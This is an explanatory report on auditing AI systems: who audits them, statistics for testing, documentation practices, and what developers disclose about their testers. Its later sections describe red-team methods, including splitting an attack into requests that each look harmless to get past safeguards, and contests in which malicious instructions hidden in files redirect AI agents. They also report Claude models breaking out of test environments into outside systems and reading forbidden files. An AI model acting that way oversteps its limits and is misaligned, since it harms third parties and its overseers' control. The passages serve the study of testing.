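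The mix of people also varied with the subject of the audit. Developers mostly checked the links between a system's components. Subject experts and users checked how the system fitted into a workplace. Managers and policymakers took part when one company had built another's model into its product. This supports the idea that the skills for an audit should be chosen to suit the question the audit is meant to answer.

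The study by Davis and colleagues is weaker evidence about what auditors themselves need to know. More than half of the documents specify no auditor role, and those that use the word "auditor" mostly omit the auditor's position and qualifications. Most of the audits had no independent external auditor, and nearly three-quarters took an internal approach. Davis and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where external auditors must complete set training.

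About two-thirds of the documents only propose or outline an audit, and a proposal can list roles that nobody has to fill. The average of three roles therefore partly reflects what researchers think an audit should involve. The searches ended in November 2024 and covered mainly academic databases, so they would have missed much of what commercial auditors do.

### Interviewing

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, describe an assessment procedure that they tried on real systems. An outside assessor first finds the people who fill six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of affected communities. The assessor interviews them about each stage of the system's life, from its original purpose to its monitoring after release, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then grades each stage on a four-point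 scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading" and writes a report with an overall grade. One possible overall grade is that the assessor did not get enough access to judge.

Two of the researchers tested this by interviewing four employees about a large company's tool for tagging business documents and seven people about a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. Each interview lasted one to two hours. The company had already abandoned its tool, and the interviews helped to explain why, revealing problems that a test of the model's accuracy would have missed. One designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The company's leaders had wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, and nobody had properly consulted the staff who were meant to use the tool.

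In the trials, some people without a technical background struggled with the interview questions. One user of the housing tool doubted that their answers had helped, and thought that people in need of housing might not understand the questions at all. Kim and colleagues conclude that an assessor must be able to rephrase questions for non-technical people without losing their purpose, and that training and certification should cover this. The laws on AI auditors contain no requirement this specific. Assessors also have to piece together events that nobody present remembers, as with the housing tool, which three successive teams had worked on.

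The researchers then gave six practitioners a ten-minute presentation of the procedure and asked for their opinions. Two did not think assessors would be prone to mistakes when using it. Three others thought errors could arise from gaps in an assessor's skills or from assessors judging the same evidence differently.

This is useful but early evidence. The researchers ran the trials themselves. They collected no data, model results or documents, so they tested the interviews but not the technical half of the procedure. They found the six practitioners through professional contacts and interviewed nobody who was seeking housing. The work received money from a university centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance.

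### Judging whether the evidence is enough

A robustness audit asks whether a system keeps working when conditions change. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, drew 43 requirements for such audits from 74 studies, then asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". The practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, on components and services from outside suppliers. The high agreement is weaker support for the requirements than it seems, because few people object to sensible precautions. Nobody has yet measured how well the requirements work in real audits.

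The paper is more helpful on what an auditor has to judge. A claim about robustness has to state which system it concerns, what behaviour is acceptable and under what conditions. For example, a developer might claim that an image classifier stays above a certain accuracy when the images contain a certain amount of noise. The auditor must decide whether the test results support that claim, which is often a statistical question.

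Suppose that a model fails on 10% of its runs. The developer changes it, and the new version really fails on 15%. How many runs of each version would a tester need in order to notice? By convention, testers accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the "5% level") and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one ("80% power"). The standard formula gives the number of runs per version, n:

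n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)²

n = 7.85 × 0.2175 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 683

The first two numbers are the normal distribution's values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the divisor is the square of the gap between the failure rates. The tester needs about 680 runs per version, or nearly 1,370 in total.

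With 150 runs per version, the chance of detecting the change falls to about one in four. The tester would probably report "no significant difference", and someone without statistical training could easily read this as proof that the new version was as safe as the old one. The number of runs needed depends heavily on the size of the gap. Telling 10% from 30% takes about 60 runs per version, while telling 10% from 12% takes about 3,800.

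The formula also assumes that every run is independent. Ten attempts at the same task are partly repeats, so 680 runs spread over 68 tasks are weaker evidence of how a model will handle new tasks than one run on each of 680 tasks. But giving both versions the same tasks usually makes the comparison more precise. An auditor needs to know enough to ask whether the tester repeated tasks and whether both versions got the same ones.

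### Whether an audit team must mirror the developers

In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026), Maurice Chiodo, a University of Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team's expertise must match the development team's role for role, because auditors can't audit a role that has no counterpart on their team. He also thinks that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as little use to them as none.

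The pymetrics audit gives this view some support, because the audit team had no psychologist and could not judge the games. Chiodo's two points are also related, since someone from the same trade is more likely to know what to ask and to notice an evasive answer.

The rule is hard to apply literally, though. Four of the eleven people interviewed in the two trials by Kim and colleagues filled more than one role, so a single auditor might mirror several roles. Many roles are also irrelevant to a given audit. For example, a team that checks the arithmetic of a bias test can manage without a counterpart to the interface designer.

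More seriously, a mirrored team would copy the developer's gaps. If a company has nobody who understands employment law, a team built to match it will have nobody either, and employment law may be where the company has gone wrong. Many development teams also have no obvious counterpart for audit method or work with affected people.

Brundage and colleagues propose an alternative, a small core team that calls in specialists. This works only if the core team recognises when it lacks the expertise it needs. Without a biologist, it may not realise that a test of dangerous biological knowledge was too easy. EU rules partly address this by requiring notified bodies to be able to judge outside experts' work. Problems can also be missed because no specialist was asked to look for them. One team might look for ways to steal the model and another might test its behaviour, while nobody checks whether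 an attacker could tamper with the training data. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to see the findings of any security testers the company hires separately.

Chiodo seems right that auditors need expertise to match every decision they mean to judge. But the team doesn't need a matching person for every job, and not every expert has to be a permanent member. None of these analyses compares what teams with visiting specialists and teams with permanent ones find in the same system, so it is unclear how much a visiting specialist misses compared with a full member.

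### Two teams in person-days

Brundage and colleagues estimate how long audits take and what they cost, but not how many days each kind of specialist works. The two examples below give such a breakdown, using assumptions and numbers of days invented for illustration.

The first example is an audit of a hiring tool like the one at pymetrics:

- Records (illustrative): the vendor has kept complete records, and the code fills eight notebooks.
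- Interviews (illustrative): the lead auditor interviews ten members of staff, at half a day each including preparation and notes.
- Scope (illustrative): the audit covers whether the games are relevant to the job, and the team talks to applicants.
- Time (illustrative): three months.

The second is an evaluation of whether a frontier model could help someone carry out cyberattacks:

- Access (illustrative): the team can use the model with and without its safeguards.
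- Reading (illustrative): security researchers read 300 records of the model's attempts, at half an hour each, which takes 20 days of seven and a half hours.
- Time (illustrative): the six weeks before release.

| Task | Hiring-tool audit: person-days (illustrative) | Cybersecurity evaluation: person-days (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing scope and access | 5: lead auditor 3, lawyer 2 | 6: lead auditor 4, lawyer 2 |
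| Checking data sources | 6: statistician | 2: machine-learning engineer |
| Reading the technical file | 4: lead auditor 2, software engineer 2 | 4: lead auditor 2, machine-learning engineer 2 |
| Designing tests | 7: statistician 4, software engineer 3 | 25: security researchers 15, machine-learning engineers 6, statistician 4 |
| Running tests | 10: software engineer 7, statistician 3 | 40: machine-learning engineers 25, software engineers 15 |
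| Judging harm | 17: psychologist 8, interviewer of applicants 5, lawyer 4 | 20: security researchers |
| Examining security | 3: security specialist | 8: security researchers |
| Checking governance | 8: lead auditor | 5: lead auditor |
| Writing the conclusion | 10: lead auditor 7, statistician 1, psychologist 1, lawyer 1 | 12: lead auditor 7, security researchers 4, statistician 1 |
| **Total** | **70** | **122** |

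The hiring audit takes 70 days of work over three months, little more than one full-time person could do, but it needs people in seven roles. The lead auditor, statistician and software engineer do 46 of those days, the psychologist nine and the security specialist three. An audit firm would need a steady flow of similar work to justify employing a psychologist, so the natural arrangement is a small permanent team that brings in specialists when needed.

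The cybersecurity evaluation takes about four people working full time for six weeks. Security researchers do 47 of the 122 days of work, more than any other group, so these specialists are the core team. The difficulty is finding several who are free during the same six weeks.

At an illustrative $2,000 per person-day, the evaluation would cost $244,000, somewhat below the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues suggest for an AAL-1 audit. The gap is plausible, because such an audit may cover several dangers and computing power costs extra. But the comparison hardly confirms the figures, since both are guesses.

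The totals also depend heavily on the assumptions. If the evaluators wanted to compare two versions of the model and detect a rise in some failure from 10% to 15%, they would need 1,366 records instead of 300. At half an hour each, reading them would take 91 days instead of 20, and the whole evaluation would take 193 days instead of 122. The team could avoid much of this reading by designing tasks that a program can mark, such as retrieving a hidden password from a computer. But good tasks of that kind take longer to design, and a program that checks only for the password will miss anything else of interest that the model did.

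The most generous assumption in the hiring audit estimate is probably that the records are complete. If nobody at the vendor can say where the data came from, checking data sources could easily take 20 days instead of six.

### Skills frameworks

The UK government plans a skills framework for AI assurance, which would be an agreed list of what people in the profession should know and be able to do. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) said it was "currently unclear" exactly what combination of skills the work requires, though the government expected the mix to include machine learning, law, and AI governance and standards. The roadmap proposed a consortium to produce the framework, and suggested that professional certification might begin with auditors, because auditing is more mature than other kinds of AI assurance.

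The government announced the consortium in June 2026. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads it and says the members include the national accreditation service and the British Standards Institution. The framework is due in the consortium's first year, which suggests publication by about the middle of 2027. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the industry body that runs the consortium's advisory group expects the framework to cover different assurance roles. On 30 November, Buckley's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (2026) described the consortium's work on the profession as still under way.

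Other organisations have moved faster, although they mostly start from jobs instead of tasks. In March, CEN-CENELEC (2026), the European standards bodies, circulated a draft agreement on AI job profiles, with a table that maps each role to areas of skill. The organisation behind SFIA, an international framework that grades digital skills on seven levels of responsibility, has matched a set of European profiles to these levels in *Illustrative levelled role archetypes for CWA 18398 AI Professional Role Profiles*. It treats AI assurance as a set of responsibilities that engineers, operators, managers and independent reviewers share, and warns that a job title such as "AI auditor" does not establish who is accountable for what.

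The IAPP, a professional association that sells training and certification, published its own framework in September. Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework* draws on the association's annual surveys, earlier research and public job profiles collected between January and July 2026. It sorts the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance.

Job profiles are good evidence of what employers ask for, but employers who are unsure what an auditor does will write vague ones. A framework that relies on job profiles may also leave out skills that employers have not learned to look for, such as the ability to explain a model to someone who needs housing. An advertisement for an AI auditor is more likely to ask for a certificate than for this ability.

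## Studies of the people who write AI documentation

Engineers and data scientists write much of the documentation for AI systems, usually alongside the work that their managers judge them on. Researchers have interviewed them about writing documentation, counted the omissions in published records and, more recently, tested whether language models could do the writing.

### Earlier studies

*Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger, Marquis and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 14 people at one large technology company, including data scientists, software engineers and project managers. The researchers interviewed them about their usual practice, gave them the full list of datasheet questions to document a dataset they had recently worked with, and then interviewed them again about how it had gone.

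The participants thought documentation was useful but had no settled way of doing it. They cared most about recording whether the company had approved a dataset for a given use, and thought less about whether using it was wise. They were unsure how much detail to give, and when they didn't know an answer, they typically didn't ask anyone. They also didn't connect the questions with the harms that datasheets are meant to prevent.

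The exercise was somewhat artificial, because participants got all the questions in one Word document, without the usual guidance on when to answer each. A team that answered them during development might do better.

Chang and Custis (2022) found similar problems when they interviewed 24 practitioners in a range of organisations for *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*. A study of 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, cited in *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), identified documentation as one of the biggest challenges in putting machine learning into use.

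*Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), a review for CDT, covers 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 21 studies with evidence about their use. Practitioners often felt that documentation counted for little in promotion decisions, and the people who wrote it often did not benefit from it. When short of time, some copied text from the records of other systems or left questions blank. Those who put off the writing forgot facts and had to reconstruct them. Some wrote that bias was irrelevant to their system because they misunderstood how bias could arise.

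Winecoff and Bogen found limited evidence that documentation leads to better decisions. In one experiment with 23 practitioners, those who received documentation with a dataset were more likely to notice ethical problems without prompting. However, practitioners struggled to say what they would do about the problems whether or not they had documentation.

### What published records leave out

Most counts of missing information use Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. According to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), a study of 32,111 model cards found that fewer than half of the models had a card, and that developers rarely filled in the sections on limitations and environmental impact. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 378 model cards and 321 dataset cards and also found little on ethics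 or caveats.

Later studies show much the same pattern. Of the 100 model cards examined in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), over 90% described the model's architecture, but only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how people can understand the model's outputs. Many mentioned safety and bias, but few in depth. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that the documentation of 100 popular datasets mostly explained how to use them, and contained much less about how they were created or who would maintain them. Developers seem to record what they already know and what helps people use their work, and mostly leave out what would require further investigation or an admission of weakness.

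The percentages depend heavily on which records researchers choose. *Studying AI Act Mentions* cites a study in which 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had documentation, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. A count of everything on the site therefore includes many uploads that hardly matter.

Automated counts can also be wrong. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) checked about 98,000 models and found training datasets listed for 39%, technical limitations for 17%, a safety risk assessment for 10% and a statement of intended use for none. The zero probably reflects a fault in the software that extracted the information, because Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, found a statement of intended use in all 48 model cards they studied.

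Toma and colleagues chose long cards for popular models, and these had gaps too. Of the 48 cards, 44 included no results for combinations of groups, such as older women, and 13 contained nothing about ethics.

These counts don't show whether a developer left a section blank because it didn't know the answer, kept it private or published it elsewhere. They also don't show whether the completed sections are accurate. Companies that sell hiring tools usually keep their technical files confidential, so the counts are weak evidence of the quality of those files.

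### How a record is made

Making a record starts with finding out who knows what. For a hiring tool like the one at pymetrics, the facts might be spread out as follows (an illustration):

| Fact | Who probably knows it | Could software extract it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of players in each set of data | Data scientist | Yes, from the data |
| Type of model and its settings | Engineer | Yes, from the code |
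| Pass rates for each group | Tester | Yes, if the tests left logs |
| Why staff filled gaps with the median | The data scientist who chose to | Only if someone wrote it down |
| How the client picked its strong performers | The client's managers | No |
| What the legal review concluded | Lawyer | Only from the lawyer's notes |
| When to retire the tool | Product manager | No |

The last column uses Winecoff and Bogen's distinction between information that software can extract from a system and information that people must supply, such as the reasons for a decision. They recommend recording these reasons during development.

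Someone then has to collect the facts. Experts consulted for *AIReg-Bench* (2025) suggested that a company might prepare for an assessment by combining business records and staff interviews in one document. Templates can help the person collecting the facts decide what to ask. *TechOps* (2025), a set of templates for the EU AI Act, sought comments from engineers, data scientists, lawyers and auditors because each group needs different information. But even with a template, a busy engineer may not reply. If nobody is responsible for the whole record, each team may fill in its own part and assume another team will do the rest.

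A reviewer then checks the documentation. They can quickly see whether every section is filled in, but to find out whether the content is true, they have to go back to the code, the test logs or the person who made the decision. At pymetrics, a second data scientist reviewed the checklist, and could probably judge the accuracy figures but might not spot a mistake about employment law.

Before a company releases a record, its managers and lawyers decide what to disclose, and they may remove details that could help a competitor or someone suing the company. Writers may already have left out details they expected to cause trouble. Winecoff and Bogen suggest that fear of legal or public-relations problems could explain why some records omit ethical concerns, but they don't present this as a finding. A company can limit the loss of detail by keeping a full internal record and publishing a shorter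 one. An auditor should then ask for the full version.

Someone has to update the documentation when the system or the law changes. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a checklist for companies that make hiring tools, with questions on how often they review their documentation and whether they have updated it for any changes to Annex IV, the AI Act's list of what the documentation must contain. Companies can easily neglect these updates because outdated documentation doesn't affect how well the product works.

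Training could fix some of these failures by helping data scientists to recognise bias, choose the right level of detail or write for readers who aren't engineers. But it can't give them more time, or the authority to make another team answer questions or to overrule a lawyer. Those problems need a manager with authority over several teams. Winecoff and Bogen describe a study in which staff who labelled data understood that racial identity is complicated, but their organisation still sorted people into fixed, mutually exclusive categories, largely because of business demands. More training for those staff would probably have changed little.

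### Hours, costs and the EU AI Act

The clearest figure for writing time comes from the first trials of a detailed format for documenting data, published in 2018. Winecoff and Bogen report that each record took two to three hours, not counting the time to gather the information. The people who proposed the format supplied this figure, and they had some interest in showing that the format was manageable. At that rate, a company with 200 datasets would need 400 to 600 hours of writing, which would cost €32,000 to €48,000 at €80 an hour (the number of datasets and the hourly rate are illustrative). Gathering the information could easily cost more, especially if people have left the company.

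A technical file for the AI Act covers much more than data, and reliable figures for its cost are hard to find. Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026), in *From Obligation to Specification*, come closest to measuring the work. They interviewed ten experts, half of them academics, and surveyed 15 professionals in early 2026. Seven of the 15 spent less than ten hours a month working out what regulations required of their projects and checking compliance. Those hours covered data protection law as well as the AI Act, so the time spent on AI documentation alone was presumably lower.

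This more likely means that most of the work has not begun than that the work is light. Only one of the 15 said that their organisation had fully put its internal requirements into practice. Those who estimated their future workload expected it to grow considerably, in some cases by half. Six relied mainly on checklists, tables or wikis filled in by hand, and none had software that collected evidence automatically. Interviewees from industry said that people often did AI Act work on a best-effort basis. One survey respondent's main difficulty was finding the capacity for it alongside daily delivery pressures.

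The survey is too small to describe European companies in general. The researchers recruited people partly through their own networks, a third of the respondents worked in research, and only five worked on high-risk uses. Lai and colleagues also propose an AI tool for this kind of work, which gives them a reason to emphasise how laborious the current methods are, although the low hours in the survey do little to support that point. Other research on preparing for the Act is on a similar scale. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (2026) draws on interviews with 11 practitioners, each lasting about half an hour.

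A more basic weakness of self-reports is that people may not remember how long they spent, may not want to admit that they copied a section from an old file, and can't report an omission they never noticed. Researchers could learn more by timing a team as it prepares a real file and then checking the file against the system.

Lai and colleagues cite interviews with 23 organisations in which high costs and tight deadlines for meeting AI standards were a particular problem for start-ups and other small companies. Learning what the Act requires takes about as long for a firm with one product as for a firm with fifty, so the small firm spends far more time per product. The Act lets small companies provide the required information in a simplified form, but they still have to find it. This can be easier in a firm of ten people, where the writer may have built half the system and can readily ask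 the colleagues who built the rest. The greater danger in such a firm is losing the one person who knows most of the facts.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The makers of large general-purpose models have far more money and staff than most firms preparing for the AI Act, so their disclosure records help distinguish a lack of resources from a lack of willingness. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores these companies on 100 items of information they could disclose. For the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13.

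Seven of the companies wrote their own reports, down from fourteen the year before. They had four weeks, with up to two more on request, to collect information from different teams and decide what they could release. One company that declined in 2025 said its team was too busy. The researchers searched public sources for information on six companies that did not submit reports. They then sent every company its draft scores, and the companies' replies raised the scores by nearly ten points on average. A company's score therefore depends partly on whether it assigns someone to answer the researchers.

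The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The comparison exaggerates the decline, because the researchers made many of the questions stricter, kept only nine of the old ones unchanged and scored a different group of companies. But some companies became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but it did not do so for its 2025 model.

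IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The gap was widest on the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model. IBM earned all 34 points available for these, while Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each earned three at most. Those three companies very probably have staff who know how much computing power they used. Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits, which discourage companies from describing their training data, and to competition over computing power. They also conclude that much of the variation reflects each company's choice, since IBM operates in the same industry and disclosed nearly everything.

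Company size explains little of the difference in scores. After IBM, the best scores went to Writer and AI21 Labs, which are much smaller than Google or Meta. All three sell mainly to other businesses, whose purchasing departments may ask more questions than ordinary users do. The index awards points for disclosure and doesn't test whether the information is correct, so a high score is evidence that a company was open and put effort into its report, but not that its model is safe.

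### Documentation drafted by language models

If time is the main obstacle, language models could help by writing the first draft. An early system, described in *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024), produced longer cards than people did, but its cards still included invented content.

Toma and colleagues ran two more recent tests on their 48 cards. In the first, one of Google's Gemini models rearranged each card to fit a standard template, with instructions to add nothing. The researchers then compared the old and new versions by hand. The typical card lost 4.5% of its information completely, but the worst kept less than half of its information intact. The model also invented or misread something in 147 of 1,440 sections, or about 10%.

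These errors were most common in the sections on intended users and on ethics, where they affected 15 of the 48 cards. The model often made up a broad audience for a product. In one card it added general claims about safety practices that were not in the original. Toma and colleagues consider such additions mostly vague and easy to correct. That seems to understate the problem with the safety claims, since a reader could believe the developer had done the work they describe.

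In the second test, the researchers removed the existing cards and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new ones from the files published with each model and any research paper about it. A jury of language models found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards, or 54%. The other 22 each had one to three faulty sections out of 34. Only about 2% of all sections were wrong, but nearly half of the cards contained a mistake, which matters more to someone who has to sign a whole card.

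In 60% of the errors, the card did not match the source it cited, for example by giving the wrong dataset size. Another 23% were guesses that the sources did not support. Some errors arose because the sources disagreed. The research paper for Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, describes audio input with 80 channels, while the configuration file for the version in question specifies 128. A better language model might notice the conflict, but resolving it may take someone who knows which version the company released.

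The 54% figure has three weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the two main jurors, so it was judging its own output. The researchers did not check the verdicts by hand because that would have taken expert knowledge and a lot of time. The jurors received only the files that each card cited, so they could not detect whether the card had missed something important in another file.

Seven of the generated cards left blank the section on how developers had prepared the training data, compared with 20 of the originals. But 12 generated cards gave no caveats, compared with 3 originals, and 17 did not say what the training data were, compared with 3 originals. The language model could use details from papers and files, but it could not ask the developers about their concerns.

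Results for ordinary commercial products could be worse, because research papers were the most useful input and few companies publish one about a hiring tool. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes.

Wan and colleagues tested language models on a related task, collecting facts that a company has already published. For the six companies that had not submitted reports, they compared their own searches with those of an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. Out of 100 items per company, the agent found additional information on an average of 13 and missed information that people had found on an average of 8. It was good at finding facts scattered across many web pages and worse at questions that required a close reading of a few long documents. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, and it often took an expert to tell the difference.

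Lai and colleagues surveyed 15 practitioners. Nine would let an AI agent work on documentation, and eight preferred that a person be required to approve the result. Most would tolerate an error rate of no more than 10%.

Approving a card could take nearly three hours if a reviewer spent, say, five minutes checking each of its 34 sections against its sources. Much of this work requires patience more than expertise, and other software could do part of it. Judging whether the caveats are adequate requires someone who knows the subject, and filling the gaps requires someone who can get answers from other teams.

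Automation could also remove one of the benefits of writing a record by hand. "Datasheets for Datasets" deliberately leaves the answers for people to write, because its questions are meant to make developers think about their data. A data scientist who has to explain why applicants with missing scores were dropped may realise that dropping them was a bad idea. They are less likely to realise this when approving a paragraph written by a language model.

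## What developers disclose about their own and contracted testers

The companies that make the most capable models describe their testing in system cards, reports published with each release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model, except that Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. The card is more than 200 pages long, and details of who tested the model, how long they had and what they could see are scattered through it.

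The table lists that model's main testers and some testers of models from three other developers. The OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek rows cover models from 2025, which newer ones have since replaced.

| Model | Tester | Kind of tester | Risk tested | Time or amount of work | Access | Who published the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Anthropic's staff | Employees | All | Throughout training | Versions with and without safeguards, plus internal records | Anthropic |
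| Mythos 5.1 | Biology and chemistry panels | Employees and outside experts | Weapons | 16 hours for one exercise | Early version without safeguards | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5.1 | METR (2026) | Unpaid nonprofit | Automation of AI research | 10 business days | The model with its reasoning visible, plus answers from staff | METR and Anthropic |
| Fable 5.1 | Trajectory Labs | Contracted firm | Cyberattacks | About 74 hours | The model with safeguards | Anthropic |
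| Fable 5.1 | 10a Labs | Contracted firm | Cyberattacks | Over 6,700 prompts | The model with safeguards | Anthropic |
| Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan | Outside firm | Cyberattacks, hidden malicious instructions | Mostly automated attacks | The model with most safeguards | Anthropic |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Over 400 people | Outside testers and experts | Several | Over 9,000 hours in total | Development versions and finished products | OpenAI |
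| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Companies and civil-society groups | Paid outside groups | Cyberattacks, weapons, autonomy, social harms | Some weeks | Outputs only | Google |
| DeepSeek R1 and V3.1 (2025) | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Government | Security, censorship, general ability | After release | Downloaded copies of the models | CAISI |

In its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI bases its claim that the model resists jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) partly on testing by its own staff and by outsiders. It also ran automated attackers it had built and repeated jailbreaks that had worked on earlier models. In its shorter safety overview, OpenAI mentions difficult requests written by human red teamers.

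The amounts of work are hard to compare because Trajectory Labs' is given in hours and 10a Labs' in prompts. A person can take an hour to write a prompt, while a program can generate one in a fraction of a second.

### Permanent teams

Anthropic ran most of the tests of Mythos 5.1 in-house. Its employees can use a model in their own work for weeks before release, which contractors can rarely do. When Anthropic judged whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research, it relied most on this experience and concluded that the model was not close to replacing its researchers.

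Employees can also build tests from private material. In Anthropic's CoBench, a model receives the company's code, logs and staff messages as they stood on a past date and must find the cause of a fault that engineers later solved. An outside tester would need access to all those messages to run this test.

Outsiders can't check many of Anthropic's measures of how far AI speeds up its research, because the company redacted them from the public version of its August 2026 risk report.

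In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November card, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the company's decisions about risk thresholds "a function of vibes". He thinks most of the decisions are good and agrees with the one on biological weapons, but disagrees with the one on automated AI research. He also asks what higher score would have crossed the biology threshold. The question seems reasonable, because readers can't check a judgement against an unstated standard.

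These teams automate much of their testing. To test whether Mythos 5.1 would help with covert influence campaigns, Anthropic used 16 scenarios and had another Claude model play the user in ten conversations for each. Its policy experts wrote the instructions for the simulated users and reviewed transcripts. A few people can run many tests this way, but the team still needs someone who knows what a covert campaign looks like.

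Anthropic also sometimes skips the most laborious tests when a model does not advance the state of the art, to save its specialists' time. These tests include uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

### Specialist firms and individual experts

Developers bring in outside experts for subjects they need only occasionally. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic assembled experts in virology, biosecurity, and chemical and biological defence. The experts tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model and then rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (as good as a world-leading expert).

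The biologists' median score was 2. Two of the chemistry experts thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. If Anthropic had hired only one chemist, its chemistry result would have depended heavily on which expert it chose.

In another exercise, five biologists with PhDs each worked with a specialist in language models for 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Some were experts in plant disease and others were general microbiologists. The graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, although the experts did slightly better because they noticed technical problems the model had missed.

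The tester's job requires specialist knowledge. Anthropic found that the model made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and presented guesses as dose figures, and that users who knew how to challenge it were more likely to catch these mistakes. A tester without that knowledge might accept an unworkable plan and so overestimate the danger.

Mowshowitz quotes figures for a larger exercise with Mythos 5.2, in which each of two scenarios had 16 participants. If nobody took part twice and everyone used the full 16 hours, the participants spent 512 hours in total, or about 68 working days of seven and a half hours, not counting the graders' time.

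The contracted cybersecurity testing was smaller. Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours, or about ten working days, testing safeguards. The hypothetical cybersecurity evaluation described earlier took 122 working days, but its scope was broader. Trajectory Labs sent over 6,500 requests, or about one every 41 seconds, so software probably sent many of them.

Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible ways around the safeguards. Anthropic read the transcripts and decided that one was permitted defensive work. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into requests that each looked harmless. Four of these led to a working exploit, always with help from a weaker model, and Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well alone. Anthropic may be right, and it published enough detail for readers to follow its reasoning. But it was interpreting a contractor's findings about its own model,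 and the card doesn't include the contractor's report.

Contract terms are mostly private. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that its payments to outside assessors never depend on the results, and that it reviews what they publish for confidential material and factual errors. This review protects trade secrets but also gives the company a chance to ask for gentler wording.

#### Safeguards and containment

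The version of a model that outside testers receive can matter more than how long they have it. Anthropic now requires external tests to run with its blocking classifiers on. These programs detect dangerous requests and may pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one set of coding tests with Gray Swan's automated attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1. The attacks succeeded in 9.26% of attempts overall, but never on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The overall rate is useful to customers, who get the same mixture of models, but it is very weak evidence about Fable 5.1 itself.

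Outside testers also need to know the developer's settings. Gray Swan found that some runs it had labelled "without thinking" for earlier cards had used the models' reasoning mode because Anthropic had changed a default.

Incidents during testing give Anthropic reasons for stricter rules. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that Claude models reached the internet from or through third-party test environments and broke into the systems of three organisations. An outside partner later saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in the test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity. A firm that tests hacking ability therefore needs people who can build a secure test environment as well as people who can hack, and the developer has to check that the firm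 has both.

### Networks and crowds of testers

Developers also pay larger numbers of people for small amounts of work. OpenAI set up its Red Teaming Network in 2023 and told applicants they might work as little as five to ten hours a year. It pays members for each project and often requires non-disclosure agreements. The outsiders who tested GPT-5 worked about 22 hours on average, although some probably worked far more than others.

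Testers contracted for short periods can bring a wider range of languages, professions and ideas for misusing a model than any permanent team would have. A nurse, for example, may think of a dangerous question about medication that an engineer wouldn't. But someone who works on a model for three days can't learn much about how it behaves over months, and may never find out what the company did with their report.

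Anthropic hires crowd workers through data-work platforms to compare answers, evaluate safety and attack its models. Its contracts with the platforms set standards for the workers' pay and wellbeing. The card's description of this arrangement does not include the number of workers, their hours or their pay rates.

Competitions can attract still more people. Gray Swan runs public contests in which participants try to make AI agents obey malicious instructions hidden in emails, files or web pages. It worked with model developers and the US and UK government institutes to turn the entries into a benchmark of 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios. Contestants often tailor attacks to the models in the contest, so those models tend to score worse on the benchmark than other models. Anthropic now reports scores only for models that were not in the contests.

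### Unpaid evaluators

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, tested Mythos 5.1 without payment from Anthropic, but it still depended on the company for access and much of its evidence. METR ran only three tests of its own. Anthropic supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member.

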